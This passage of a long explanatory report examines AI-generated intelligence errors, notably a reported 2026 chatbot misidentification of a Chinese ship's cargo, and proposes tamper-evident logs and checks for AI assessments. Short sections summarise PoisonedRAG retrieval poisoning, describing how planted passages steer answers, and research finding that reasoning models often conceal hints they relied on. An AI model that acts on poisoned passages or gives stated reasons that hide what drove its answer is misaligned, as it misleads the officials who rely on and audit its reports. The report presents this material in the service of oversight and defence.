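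On these facts the judge should probably exclude the sentence about Uncle, even if the rest of the summary is admissible. The prosecutor could then use the summary only to locate the two messages, offer the messages themselves with a Rule 902(14) certificate for the phone's image, and call an officer who knows the local slang.

A planted message would be a harder problem, because the four conditions mostly test what the tool did with its data. Given the files on Wilson's laptop, an excellent tool would have reported an assassination plot and cited the letter that described it. Its error rate would have been irrelevant, and the defence would still have needed the disk image to find NetWire.

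Even when used as an index, the summary could still omit a message, such as one on Thursday in which the owner told Uncle no. US prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, but they can easily overlook a message that nobody on their side has read. The defence therefore needs the full set of messages and a way to search them, even if the jury never sees the AI summary.

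## The false AI report on a Chinese ship, and other failures of 2026

CNN has reported a real mistake similar to the invented example of the phone summary that turned "tools" into "weapons". In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces nearly boarded the ship. In the same war, a US missile killed more than 150 people at an Iranian school that an American database apparently still listed as a military site.

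### What CNN reported

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story of the ship for CNN on 18 September. They relied on four anonymous sources, who described roughly this sequence:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees the US military's commando forces, had intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The analyst put a query about it to an AI chatbot.
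2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. It wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.
4. The report circulated within the military, which made plans to intercept the ship.
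5. Armed personnel prepared to board, and military aircraft took off.
6. Just before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and they stopped the operation.

The stages involving the chatbot come from Schuler's summary, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026). A long extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) shows how many people supported each military detail. Two of the four sources described the preparations to board. One of those two and a third person said aircraft were in the air.

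One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second claim is one person's judgement, and a boarding might not have led to shooting. But China could have treated an armed search of its ship as an attack, and the Americans would have found no nuclear components to justify it.

### One report and its retellings

Within three days, outlets in Singapore, Israel and China had also reported the story. Their reports add almost no evidence because they all trace back to CNN. Counting them separately would repeat the mistake that made Curveball's story look well supported. Even CNN's four sources may not be independent, since some could have learned of the episode from the same internal account.

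No official has confirmed the story in this coverage. Schuler reports that Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The account is still fairly credible because more than one person supported the most serious military details. The claim that the report was "entirely false" is less certain because it comes from one source.

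The retellings also introduced errors. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, an analyst at Special Operations Command discovered that the report came from AI. In CNN's account, that analyst wrote the report, and other officials discovered the problem. The difference affects what can be learned from the episode, because an author who catches a mistake late has still checked the work, whereas in CNN's account the author's own checks failed and others had to find the mistake.

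CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, and the public accounts do not name the ship. Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. If the analyst put classified intercepts into an ordinary commercial chatbot, that alone would probably have been a serious security breach, but the same query on an approved government system might have broken no rules.

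### How a true manifest can lead to a false report

The public accounts do not explain how the chatbot went wrong. Feng quotes the technology website Ars Technica, which called it a case of "hallucinating AI", meaning AI that makes things up. That may be right, but a chatbot can also draw a false conclusion from true information.

Suppose a manifest lists 12 crates of vacuum pumps for a food company, and an intelligence agency has intercepted a call in which the shipping agent worries about an inspection. Export controls cover some powerful vacuum pumps because uranium enrichment plants use them, but food companies also use vacuum pumps for packaging and freeze-drying. A chatbot might combine these and write that the ship is carrying pumps for a nuclear weapons programme. But only the manifest describes the cargo, and it doesn't give the size of the pumps. The agent may have been worried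 about unpaid customs duty.

The public information would show only what such pumps can do, and the call would show only that the agent was nervous. Neither would confirm this conclusion, but a reader who learned that it drew on public information and signals intelligence might think that both had.

The real report may have had a similar weakness. Feng describes the signals intelligence as being about the manifest. If so, the chatbot may have had only one source on what was aboard, plus general background on what such goods are for. That source may also have been no more reliable than the manifest, which is the shipper's own declaration. Smugglers lie on manifests, so even reading the manifest correctly would not have established what was in the containers.

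Invented facts and bad inferences call for different checks. Anyone who read the manifest would have noticed at once if the chatbot had made up an item. To correct a mistaken inference from real vacuum pumps, the analyst would also have needed to ask an engineer which pumps an enrichment plant can use, and then find out the model of the pumps listed.

### Where somebody could have caught the error

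The episode passed through several stages at which intelligence staff or military planners would ordinarily check the work:

| Stage | An ordinary check | What happened, on CNN's account |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the cargo | Read the manifest entry and ask a specialist what the goods are for | The chatbot's wrong identification went into the report |
| Writing the report | Describe the sources and make clear which findings came from AI | Officials discovered the role of AI only when they looked into the report |
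| Releasing the report | Have a second person compare the main claim with the evidence | The false claim circulated, so any review failed to stop it |
| Planning the operation | Trace the claim to its source before sending forces | Officials did this only after aircraft had taken off |

The error was easiest to correct at the start, when the analyst could have fixed it alone, without having to recall a report or an aircraft. But the analyst had chosen to ask the chatbot, and so was also the person most likely to trust its answer. Defense One (2026) cites research that found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results.

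A specialist would have been a better safeguard than a second general reader. In 2002 the US Department of Energy at least put on record its objection to the CIA's reading of Iraq's aluminium tubes. If a single analyst can go from a question to a finished report with a chatbot, the people who would object may never be consulted.

The check that worked is also the hardest to evaluate, because the public accounts do not explain why officials looked again. A rule may have required them to examine the underlying intelligence before any boarding, in which case the military had a working safeguard that operated dangerously late. But if they looked again only because one officer happened to find the report odd, a less suspicious officer might have let the boarding go ahead.

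### What the official format added

Schuler writes that the report's familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. The format provided no evidence about the cargo, but it made the report more credible because readers associate it with a trained analyst weighing the sources and colleagues reviewing the draft.

That association was never completely reliable, as Curveball's unvetted reports showed. But before language models, an analyst had to write each part of a report, and a blank space under "source" might have prompted some thought. A chatbot can fill in every part in seconds, including the source descriptions and words of likelihood that Directive 203 requires, even if nobody has assessed a source or estimated a likelihood.

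Using AI for the second step also did not test the first, because a chatbot asked to put findings into a standard form normally treats them as given. A careful human editor might have asked how the analyst knew what was in the crates. The conversion can also remove signs of doubt. A chat window shows that a machine produced the answer, and it may show the question and any hesitation in the wording. Once the text is in an official template, a reader sees none of this unless the analyst includes it.

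Many of the report's recipients may also have been unable to check the intercepts, because agencies restrict access to signals intelligence. CNN asked Special Operations Command Pacific for comment, which suggests that the analyst may have worked there, although the ship was in the Middle East. If so, the people planning the boarding may have belonged to a different command and never met the analyst. The report's format would then have been one of the few signs of quality they had.

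### A similar accusation without a chatbot

The United States has made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 it accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US forces followed the ship for weeks. Inspectors then searched it at the Saudi port of Dammam and did not find the chemicals.

This is a good reason not to blame the 2026 episode on AI alone. Human analysts also misread cargoes, and commanders sometimes act on thin evidence. Banning chatbots would not have added the missing checks. But weeks of diplomacy over the Yinhe accusation gave both governments time to agree on an inspection, while in 2026 events reached the point of an armed boarding before anyone discovered how the analyst had identified the cargo.

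### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was far worse than the near miss at sea, but the evidence that AI caused it is weaker. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports more than 150 deaths. *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, gives about 175 to 180, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

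People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates with outdated intelligence from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Military Times. Nobody had updated the information to show that there was a school. Particle.news reports that an agency database still labelled the building a military site.

There is also evidence that someone in the US government knew the site was a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which retells reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says the military missed a note identifying it as one. This may be consistent with the account of outdated data, since the note could have been in one place while the targeting staff worked from an uncorrected entry in another. Before the Iraq war, a warning that a source was a fabricator similarly stayed separate from his report.

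AI's role is less clear. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said US forces had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help choose targets, and insisted that people had approved the strike. According to Military Times, The Washington Post reported that in the first 24 hours of the campaign, targeting software generated hundreds of coordinates and helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets. These statements make it plausible that software handled the school's coordinates, but they do not show that it selected the school or that a person would have chosen differently without it.

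Albergotti reports that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign blame humans, not AI. They may well be right that humans were responsible for the outdated entry, but AI could still have contributed. If a person fails to correct a database, software can turn the outdated entry into coordinates faster than anyone checks them. Some of these sources may also have had reasons to defend the military's new tools, which is difficult to judge because they are anonymous.

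Cooper's statement that people approved the strike doesn't establish what they checked. An officer can read the label "military site" and approve the target without looking for newer evidence about the building. Military Times reports that the inquiries centered on whether a person had verified the target's accuracy, and that the people asking were still waiting for an official explanation.

The pace of the campaign made checking targets harder, but not impossible. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If each took 15 minutes to check, a thousand would take 250 hours, which about 31 people could do in eight hours. The military could also have checked many of them before the war began. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led some of the Pentagon's first major AI projects, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also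 said that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017, well before the current AI tools, he could hardly find people for the work.

Checking the chatbot's claim against the manifest might have exposed the error about the ship's cargo, but a similar check would not have been enough at Minab. The agency's database was itself wrong, so the school's coordinates would have matched it. To catch that kind of error, an analyst needs newer information from another source, such as a recent satellite image showing a playground.

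### The case for moving quickly

Officials want AI partly because the United States collects more raw intelligence than people can read, and partly because they think AI will speed up decisions about which targets to strike and which forces to move. They also told CNN that the country must not fall behind in case it has to fight China or another adversary that could use AI to keep an advantage.

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned this argument into policy with an Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy. "We will unleash experimentation, eliminate bureaucratic barriers", he said in the speech announcing it. Schuler reports that the strategy aims to make the military an "AI-first" force, with AI supporting decisions from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps that lead to an attack. According to The Jerusalem Post, a memo on the strategy promised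 the department's three million civilian and military staff direct access to leading AI models at every level of classification.

The concern about adversaries has some basis. About a week before CNN's story, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an Iran-linked actor using its Claude models to collect information on US naval forces. Schuler writes that the actor used Claude to help build software to identify and track naval positions from public information. An American commander who refused all such tools might learn less about an enemy's ships than the enemy learned about American ones.

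This argument is strongest when there is far too much material for people to read, as with half a million intercepted messages. It is a much weaker reason for skipping the check on the Chinese ship. Few cargoes require a decision within seconds, as incoming missiles may. A person can read the relevant lines of a manifest in minutes, and a cargo ship travelling at 14 knots covers only 14 nautical miles in an hour. Unless the ship was about to reach port, the military probably had time to call an engineer before preparing to board.

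Hegseth's phrase "bureaucratic barriers" covers both purchasing rules and reviews of reports, so much also depends on which barriers officials remove. Removing a slow purchasing rule might give analysts a better chatbot without weakening any check on their reports. But if a unit drops its second review to save time, it loses a chance to catch the chatbot's errors.

The Pentagon already had principles that might have helped. Schuler notes that they require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, and people to exercise appropriate judgement over its use. But CNN found that systems and safety procedures varied across the military and the intelligence agencies, with no single standard for verifying information from AI. An analyst told only that AI must be "traceable" still has to guess whether to attach the chatbot's answer to a report, or whom to ask before releasing the report.

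Decentralised adoption has some advantages, since a navy unit tracking ships and an office managing budgets need different tools. But both can follow one rule about disclosing AI findings. A common rule is most needed when a report leaves the unit that wrote it, because the new readers may not know that unit's habits.

### Reactions in Beijing and Washington

CNN published its story six days before Chinese President Xi Jinping was due in Washington, where he and President Donald Trump were expected to discuss AI. In the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, Feng presented the episode as a reason for China and the United States to cooperate on AI safety. Shen Yi of Fudan University told the paper that the two countries could set up ways to keep technical failures from becoming security crises without sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data. The proposal is sensible, even though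 Chinese state media had an obvious interest in an embarrassing American mistake. A quick call between the two militaries might have helped if the boarding had gone ahead, but not with identifying the cargo, which was the analyst's task. US officials might also have been reluctant to ask China about a ship they suspected of carrying nuclear parts.

Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended the traditional practice of checking information against multiple sources. This is good advice if the sources are independent. Asking a second chatbot to read the same manifest might catch a made-up item, but it would add no information about what was in the containers.

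IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported on 22 September that three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had demanded investigations into reported AI failures in US military and intelligence operations. They warned that unreliable data and falsehoods from AI could lead to lethal mistakes. Minab fits the first danger and the Chinese ship the second, so an investigation that looked only for chatbot errors could miss the outdated database in the Minab case.

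The senators' party was in the minority, so they could press for an investigation but not compel one on their own. Investigators with access to classified material could answer many questions that CNN's reporters could not, including what the manifest listed and why officials took a second look. To find out how the chatbot came to describe the listed cargo as nuclear, they would also need the analyst's questions and the chatbot's answers, if anyone had kept them.

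## Recording how an AI system reached an assessment

A finished intelligence report normally does not include the questions an analyst asked a chatbot or the chatbot's answers. A chain of custody lets a court trace a laptop from one person to the next. An AI-produced assessment needs a similar record, tracing its information from the original documents to the officer who approved the text.

### What the record would contain

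The law firm Jones Walker lists what an organisation may have to reconstruct about a decision that AI contributed to: the system and version, the information that went in, the output, the controls that applied, the reviewer and the action that followed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes logs for AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. It adds items such as messages between agents, the details of each call to a tool, and requests for human approval. For an intelligence report, the record might contain the following:

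| Part of the record | What to keep | What a reviewer could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Each document's identifier, hash and custody record | Whether the system read the same file that the agency collected |
| Model | Name, exact version and settings | Whether test results for the tool apply to the version the analyst used |
| Instructions | The analyst's request and any standing instructions | Whether the wording suggested the answer |
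| Retrieved passages | The search terms and the text that came back | What the system had to work with |
| Tool calls | Each database query or calculation, with its result | Whether the error came from another program |
| Outputs | Every draft, including rejected ones | Whether the analyst kept asking until the answer changed |
| Human edits | Each change, with its author and time | Who removed a caveat |
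| Approvals | Who approved the text, and what they opened first | Whether the approver checked anything |

The record needs to include the system's search terms and the messages it retrieved, as well as the archive it searched. If the system retrieved 40 messages out of half a million, a reviewer needs the search terms to try others and look for what it missed. After the strike on the school in Minab, it remained unclear what the people who approved the target had checked. The last row would help answer that question.

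### Tying each claim to a passage

The record is most useful if a reader can get from a sentence in the report to the evidence for it. Take the invented manifest with 12 crates of vacuum pumps for a food company. A chatbot's report on it might make four claims:

| Claim | Passage the reader can open |
|---|---|
| The ship is carrying 12 crates of vacuum pumps | The manifest, line 31 |
| The shipping agent is worried about an inspection | The intercepted call, from 2:10 to 2:40 |
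| Uranium enrichment plants use some powerful vacuum pumps | An export control list |
| The pumps are for a nuclear weapons programme | None: inferred from the other three |

Only the fourth claim would justify boarding the ship, and it is the only one without a passage. A planner who saw this table would know to ask an engineer about the pumps.

Software can number the passages, require every sentence to cite one or carry the label "inferred", and check that any quoted words appear in the cited passage. It is less reliable at judging whether the passage supports the sentence. A system could cite line 31 of the manifest for the fourth claim, and the link would work even if line 31 didn't support the claim, so someone still has to read the cited passage.

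McMahon (2024), an analyst for the US government, gives an example from surveillance in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*. Officers following a suspected spy report that he drove through red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. McMahon says an AI tool should give those facts before it calls the driving evasive, and should cite a source on what counter-surveillance driving looks like. Readers could then accept the facts even if they reject the label.

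The link should also lead to the original source. In *Show Your Work*, a guide to the US sourcing rules, Pangea Research warns that every layer between the analyst and the original source can introduce distortion. If a chatbot cites last month's AI summary of the manifest, the link takes the reader to another summary. After a few rounds, an agency's AI reports could support one another and make one source look like several, as once happened with Curveball's story.

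### A log that exposes changes

Someone with something to hide could edit this record, so it belongs in an append-only log, where people can add entries but cannot alter or remove them without detection. The usual method is to include in each entry the hash of the previous one.

Real logs use a method such as SHA-256, but a much weaker code that can be worked out by hand shows the principle. Each letter has a number, from A = 1 to Z = 26. The running total starts at the previous entry's code, or at 0 for the first entry. For each letter, the method multiplies the total by 7, adds the letter's number and keeps only the last three digits. If the first entry is "food pumps", F gives 6, the first O gives 6 × 7 + 15 = 57, the second O gives 414, and D gives 2,902, which becomes 902. After the final S, the code is 301.

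| Entry | Text | Previous code | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Source | food pumps | 000 | 301 |
| 2. AI output | nuclear parts | 301 | 255 |
| 3. Decision | approved | 255 | 574 |

After the mistake becomes known, someone changes "food" to "fuel" in entry 1 to make the AI's answer look more reasonable. This changes the entry's code to 525, but entry 2 still contains the old code, 301. Anyone who recalculates the codes will notice the mismatch.

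A more careful forger would also put 525 into entry 2, which changes that entry's code and so forces a change to entry 3:

| Entry | Text | Previous code | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Source | fuel pumps | 000 | 525 |
| 2. AI output | nuclear parts | 525 | 279 |
| 3. Decision | approved | 279 | 798 |

This version is consistent, so a reader who sees only it can't tell that anyone has rewritten it. But a person who noted the original final code, 574, would know at once, even without having seen the entries. With three-digit codes, a forger could easily find another text that produces 301, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

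### Signatures and an outside copy

A computer can recalculate a chain of hashes quickly, so the chain alone offers little protection against the people who run the log. Digital signatures make forgery harder. An analyst signs an entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the analyst signed entry 2 with the previous entry's hash in it, a database administrator who changed 301 to 525 would also need the analyst's key to re-sign entry 2.

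Signatures don't help much if the agency controls all the keys, or if everyone who signed wants the record changed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out that an append-only log doesn't remove the need to trust its operator when the same organisation runs everything. Someone outside the agency therefore has to hold a copy of the latest hash. The agency could send one hash a day to an inspector general, a court or a congressional committee. It could also use a timestamping service that follows the internet standard RFC 3161, which signs the hash together with the time without receiving the log entries.

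Logs can also store hashes as a tree. The software hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left at the top. In a log of about a million entries, 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular entry belongs under that top hash. An agency could use this to prove to a judge that an entry is in the log without revealing the others. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for websites' security certificates, uses this kind of tree.

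The hash protects the log only after it has been sent outside the agency. If the agency sends it at midnight, someone could still rewrite a morning entry that afternoon undetected. The log also cannot reveal anything nobody recorded, such as an analyst's question to a chatbot on a private phone.

### Signed photographs and video

Photographs and videos can carry a manifest, which is a signed set of statements about the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI, tied to the file by cryptography. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for manifests, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how they work. Leica sold the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023. Adobe builds the feature into its software, and image generators attach manifests to their output.

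Suppose a port worker photographs crates on the ship's deck with such a camera. A valid signature shows which key signed the statements and that nobody has changed them since. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) stresses that the signature does not certify that the statements are true. It also does not show what is inside the crates. If the worker had pointed the camera at a fake picture on a screen, the camera would have signed that photograph too. The C2PA specification bases trust on the signer's identity, according to *Combating the Effects of Cyber-Psychosis* (2025), but that is not much help if nobody knows the signer.

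Even the protection against changes is narrower than many people assume. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) finds that the standard's only two security claims are that checking software can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to certain parts of the file. The standard does not guarantee that two checking programs will give the same result, or that either will detect a change to metadata outside the C2PA record. An examiner who wants to rely on that other metadata, as examiners did in the Turkish coup cases, still needs a hash of the entire file.

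A missing record proves very little. The standard is voluntary, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the record, so an authentic photograph that reaches an analyst through social media will often have none. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) suggests combining the record with a watermark, a signal hidden in the image. A watermark carries less information but may survive copying, and it can point to a fuller record stored elsewhere. If the image does not match its signed history, a reviewer has a concrete reason to investigate.

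### The rules for citing AI

US intelligence agencies already have rules that cover parts of such a record. Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, which ODNI signed on 2 December 2024, specifies how analysts should cite public and commercial information, including the output of generative AI. Federal News Network reported that it replaced a 2017 version that was not public. According to Pangea Research, the older version did not mention AI, and the new one treats an AI tool as a source whose reliability the reader must be able to judge.

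Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* quotes one of the standard's examples, a citation that names an AI platform and gives the whole prompt, which asks for a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from National Geographic. Zubic's blog post *ICS 206–01* lists further details that analysts should document, including the tool's version, settings, performance and training data. When a data supplier is not the original source, the citation should identify who created the data and any later changes to it. If a fast-changing source helped shape the conclusions, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year.

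These are sensible requirements, and the ship report would have been much less convincing with the chatbot's name and prompt in an endnote. But a citation is only a small part of a log. A reader who enters the Beijing prompt again may get a different report, and can't tell what changed without the original output. The standard also deals with public and commercial information, while the analyst's chatbot had combined public information with intercepts. Directive 206 covers secret sources, but ODNI lets agencies decide which types of product the directive applies to, so a hurried report may fall outside it.

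ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as Directive 505, governs the AI systems themselves. The then director, Avril Haines, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration, and ODNI later made technical amendments. Its main requirements for this purpose are:

- Agencies must be able to audit their AI, and must do so periodically.
- They must enter each model in a central registry.
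- They must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive.
- They must keep inputs and outputs traceable "to the maximum extent practicable".
- Staff remain responsible for analysis that uses AI, and must be able to challenge and reject what it produces.

The third requirement might have stopped the ship report earlier, because the report's readers would have known to ask about the chatbot. But agencies can withhold the notice for operational or security reasons or to protect their sources and methods. It is also unclear whether the directive covered the analyst, since it applies to the intelligence agencies and Special Operations Command is a military command.

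The directive has a bigger gap for free public chatbots. If an agency uses one unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else, only the directive's rules on risk management apply. Yet these may be the tools whose logs are hardest for an agency to recover. For the systems it does cover, the directive sets no period for keeping prompts or outputs, and "practicable" leaves a lot to each agency's judgement.

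### Whether prompts are federal records

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions, but it may not fill that gap. Under the National Archives' August 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using AI does not in itself create a federal record. Whether the material becomes a record depends on what happens next, such as whether the agency relies on it in a decision, circulates it or puts it into an agency system.

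In one of the guidance's two examples, an employee asks an AI platform early questions for a white paper, then changes the topic and never uses the answers. Those exchanges are probably not records, even if she saved them. In the other, a security department captures the log of an employee's AI use and relies on it in an investigation, which makes the log a record.

On these criteria, the ship analyst's exchange with the chatbot was probably a record if an agency system had captured it, because it led to an official report. But the National Archives allows agencies to destroy "intermediary" records, which people use to create a later record, once the later one exists. An agency that put the analyst's prompts in this category could delete them as soon as the report was finished. Anything that remains only on a company's servers may not count as a record, because the agency has not necessarily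 "received" it.

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, object that agencies that create no records of their AI interactions effectively shield their decisions from oversight. The argument for the narrower rule is that many prompts resemble rough notes, which agencies have never had to keep. The University of Washington similarly treats prompts and outputs as drafts unless staff rely on them for something substantive. The comparison with notes is reasonable for the abandoned white paper but not for the ship report, where the AI's answer became the main finding and the prompt is the best evidence of how that happened.

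Some local and state governments are stricter. King County, which includes Seattle, treats both prompts and results as public records if they concern county business. The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management* applies the same principle to officials who use personal accounts. The president's AI conversations may also have to be preserved as records, according to Government Executive's *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* (2026).

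An agency can keep its AI prompts on record without publishing them. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that the US housing department withheld more than 100 documents about how officials had used AI to choose regulations to change or abolish, and claimed that AI prompts were privileged as part of its internal deliberations. Even if the department is right, that privilege wouldn't justify deleting the prompts, because an inspector or a judge might still need to read them.

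### Whether AI can meet the analytic standards

McMahon considered what a generative AI tool would have to do to satisfy two of the nine tradecraft standards in Directive 203, the ones on separating evidence from judgement and on considering alternatives. The tool would have to:

- cite documents that the analyst can open, and mark exact quotations
- state its assumptions, and keep them apart from both facts and judgements
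- revise its findings when new information arrives, for instance if a later report shows that someone else was driving the suspected spy's car
- offer plausible alternative explanations, and explain why each is weaker than the main one.

McMahon thought AI tools might well manage this, but he proposed an experiment rather than reporting results from one. He also wanted ODNI to amend Directive 203 so that analysts who use generative AI must rely on their own judgement and be able to explain it. He cited studies in which some office workers let an AI tool's judgement replace their own.

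Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* presents an open research question from Air Force intelligence staff, who asked how anyone could verify that a language model's summaries were objective, politically independent and traceable to their sources. A July 2026 survey of published research, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, found that demonstrations of such systems had "substantially outpaced evaluation practice". Standard benchmarks, adversarial tests and evaluation by human analysts were largely absent.

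Models have improved a great deal since McMahon wrote in June 2024, and a current one may meet his conditions most of the time. But an agency needs to know how often a model fails on the agency's own kind of material, which published research can't yet show. Agencies could measure this themselves by having experienced analysts grade a mix of AI and human drafts against the nine standards, without knowing which are which.

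### A complete record of a false source

Every entry in an AI system's log can be accurate even if the document the system relied on is false. If an AI system had analysed Rona Wilson's laptop, for example, it could have linked each claim to a paragraph of the planted letter and recorded the letter's correct hash.

After the defence exposed the planting, investigators could still have searched the log for every assessment that had used the letter. Before the Iraq war, analysts kept using a known fabricator's report because nothing linked it to the warning about him. A log that records sources by their hashes makes that kind of link easy to build.

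An adversary can also plant material for the AI system to find. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and the model answers from them. In *PoisonedRAG* (2025), Zou and colleagues wrote false texts with two parts. One part resembled a likely question, so that the search would select the text, and the other led the model to the attackers' chosen answer. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time with five such texts per question in a collection of millions.

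Those tests used older models and questions that the attackers knew in advance, so the figure doesn't predict how a current intelligence system would perform. Better models may notice when passages contradict each other, but there may be no contradiction if an adversary wrote the only passages about a small shipping company. A human analyst could be fooled as well. The list of retrieved passages would at least let a reviewer see that all five had appeared on new websites in the same week.

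### Stated reasons and repeated answers

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text does not always accurately record how they reached the conclusion. McMahon cites a principle from the US standards institute NIST that an AI system's explanation should correctly reflect the process that produced its output.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In the other cases, the models used the hint but gave other grounds for the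 answer. Both models are now well behind the best, and newer ones may do better or worse.

For an intelligence report, the hint could be the wording of the request. If the analyst asks "which of these goods could be for a nuclear programme?", the model may pick the pumps because of the question and then cite their technical properties as the reason. The log should therefore store the stated reasoning as one more output. To find out what affected the answer, a reviewer can change one input at a time and run the system again. If it still answers "nuclear" without the intercepted call, the call was probably not essential, even if the stated reasoning cited it. If a neutral question produces "food packaging", the original wording affected the answer.

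This test is hard because, as Air University notes, identical inputs can produce different outputs. Models usually pick their words partly at random, and turning that randomness off doesn't always make the outputs match. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with the randomness off, and got 80 different answers. They traced the differences to the way servers process requests in groups. The size of a group changes the order of some calculations, which changes how the computer rounds them, and a tiny difference in rounding can change which word the model picks. When they rewrote the calculations to give the same result for any group size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

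The first difference in their test was trivial: 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". But the same kind of variation might change a report's meaning if it switched "could be nuclear components" to "are nuclear components". An agency that runs its own servers can make answers repeatable if it accepts slower processing. It usually can't do this with a commercial chatbot, so it has to keep the original output.

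Rerunning the question is still worthwhile. If the system reports nuclear parts in six of ten runs and food equipment in the other four, the commander should know that before acting on a report of nuclear parts. Ten identical answers would show only that the system is consistent, since all ten would be based on the same manifest.

### Cost, delay and secrecy

A government can easily afford to store a log of its exchanges with AI systems. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that an official put the number of AI users across the US government at more than 3.4 million in May 2026. If each had 20 exchanges a day of 10 kilobytes each, the log would grow by 680 gigabytes a day, or about 170 terabytes in a year of 250 working days. Retrieved documents would take more space, but if the agency already keeps the original, the log can hold just its hash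 and location. Agencies can also draw on existing software. The works cited in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident logs of AI agents, include Google's open-source log software and Microsoft's documentation on audit logs for its Copilot assistant.

Staff time is a larger burden. If a report makes 20 claims and each takes three minutes to compare with its passage, the check takes an hour. Checking every query this way would waste a lot of time on questions like the abandoned white paper. A reasonable compromise is to log everything automatically, delete unused exchanges after a fixed period, and require claim-by-claim checks only for reports that leave the unit.

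It is fair to object that those checks cause delay, but logging should add little because software can write the log while the analyst works. Directive 206 can allow source notes to be added later in a crisis because the documents will still exist. A chatbot conversation may no longer exist by then, especially if it took place on a company's system. Jones Walker warns that a supplier's terms can leave an organisation unable to retrieve its own prompts, outputs or logs, so agencies need to secure access to them in the contract.

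Secrecy is a more serious problem. Military planners without access to restricted intercepts can't check a cited passage themselves, but the log can record which cleared reviewer opened it and confirmed that it supported the claim. An outside body can hold hashes of the log entries without seeing any of the text. However, someone who obtains the hash of a short entry, such as "approved" or a ship's name, could hash likely guesses until one matched. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this, as long as the agency keeps the number secret.

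Spies would also want the log, because it would reveal which questions analysts were asking and which sources they relied on. Agencies can reduce that risk by splitting the log by classification and recording who reads it. The log would still be another secret to protect, so agencies have good reason to reserve the fullest records for the assessments most likely to lead to action.

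## Independent checks and the threshold for action

A commander can learn from a log how a chatbot came to report nuclear parts on a ship, but not whether the parts are there. Before sending a boarding party, the commander needs to know how strongly other checks support the report and how much confidence would justify the risk of a mistake.

### What makes a check independent

Suppose a chatbot reports nuclear parts on a ship that carries none. A second check is independent of the chatbot if it is no more likely to be wrong about that ship than about any other ship without nuclear parts. Few checks fully meet this standard, because two checks can share a source, a method, an interest or a tendency to make the same error.

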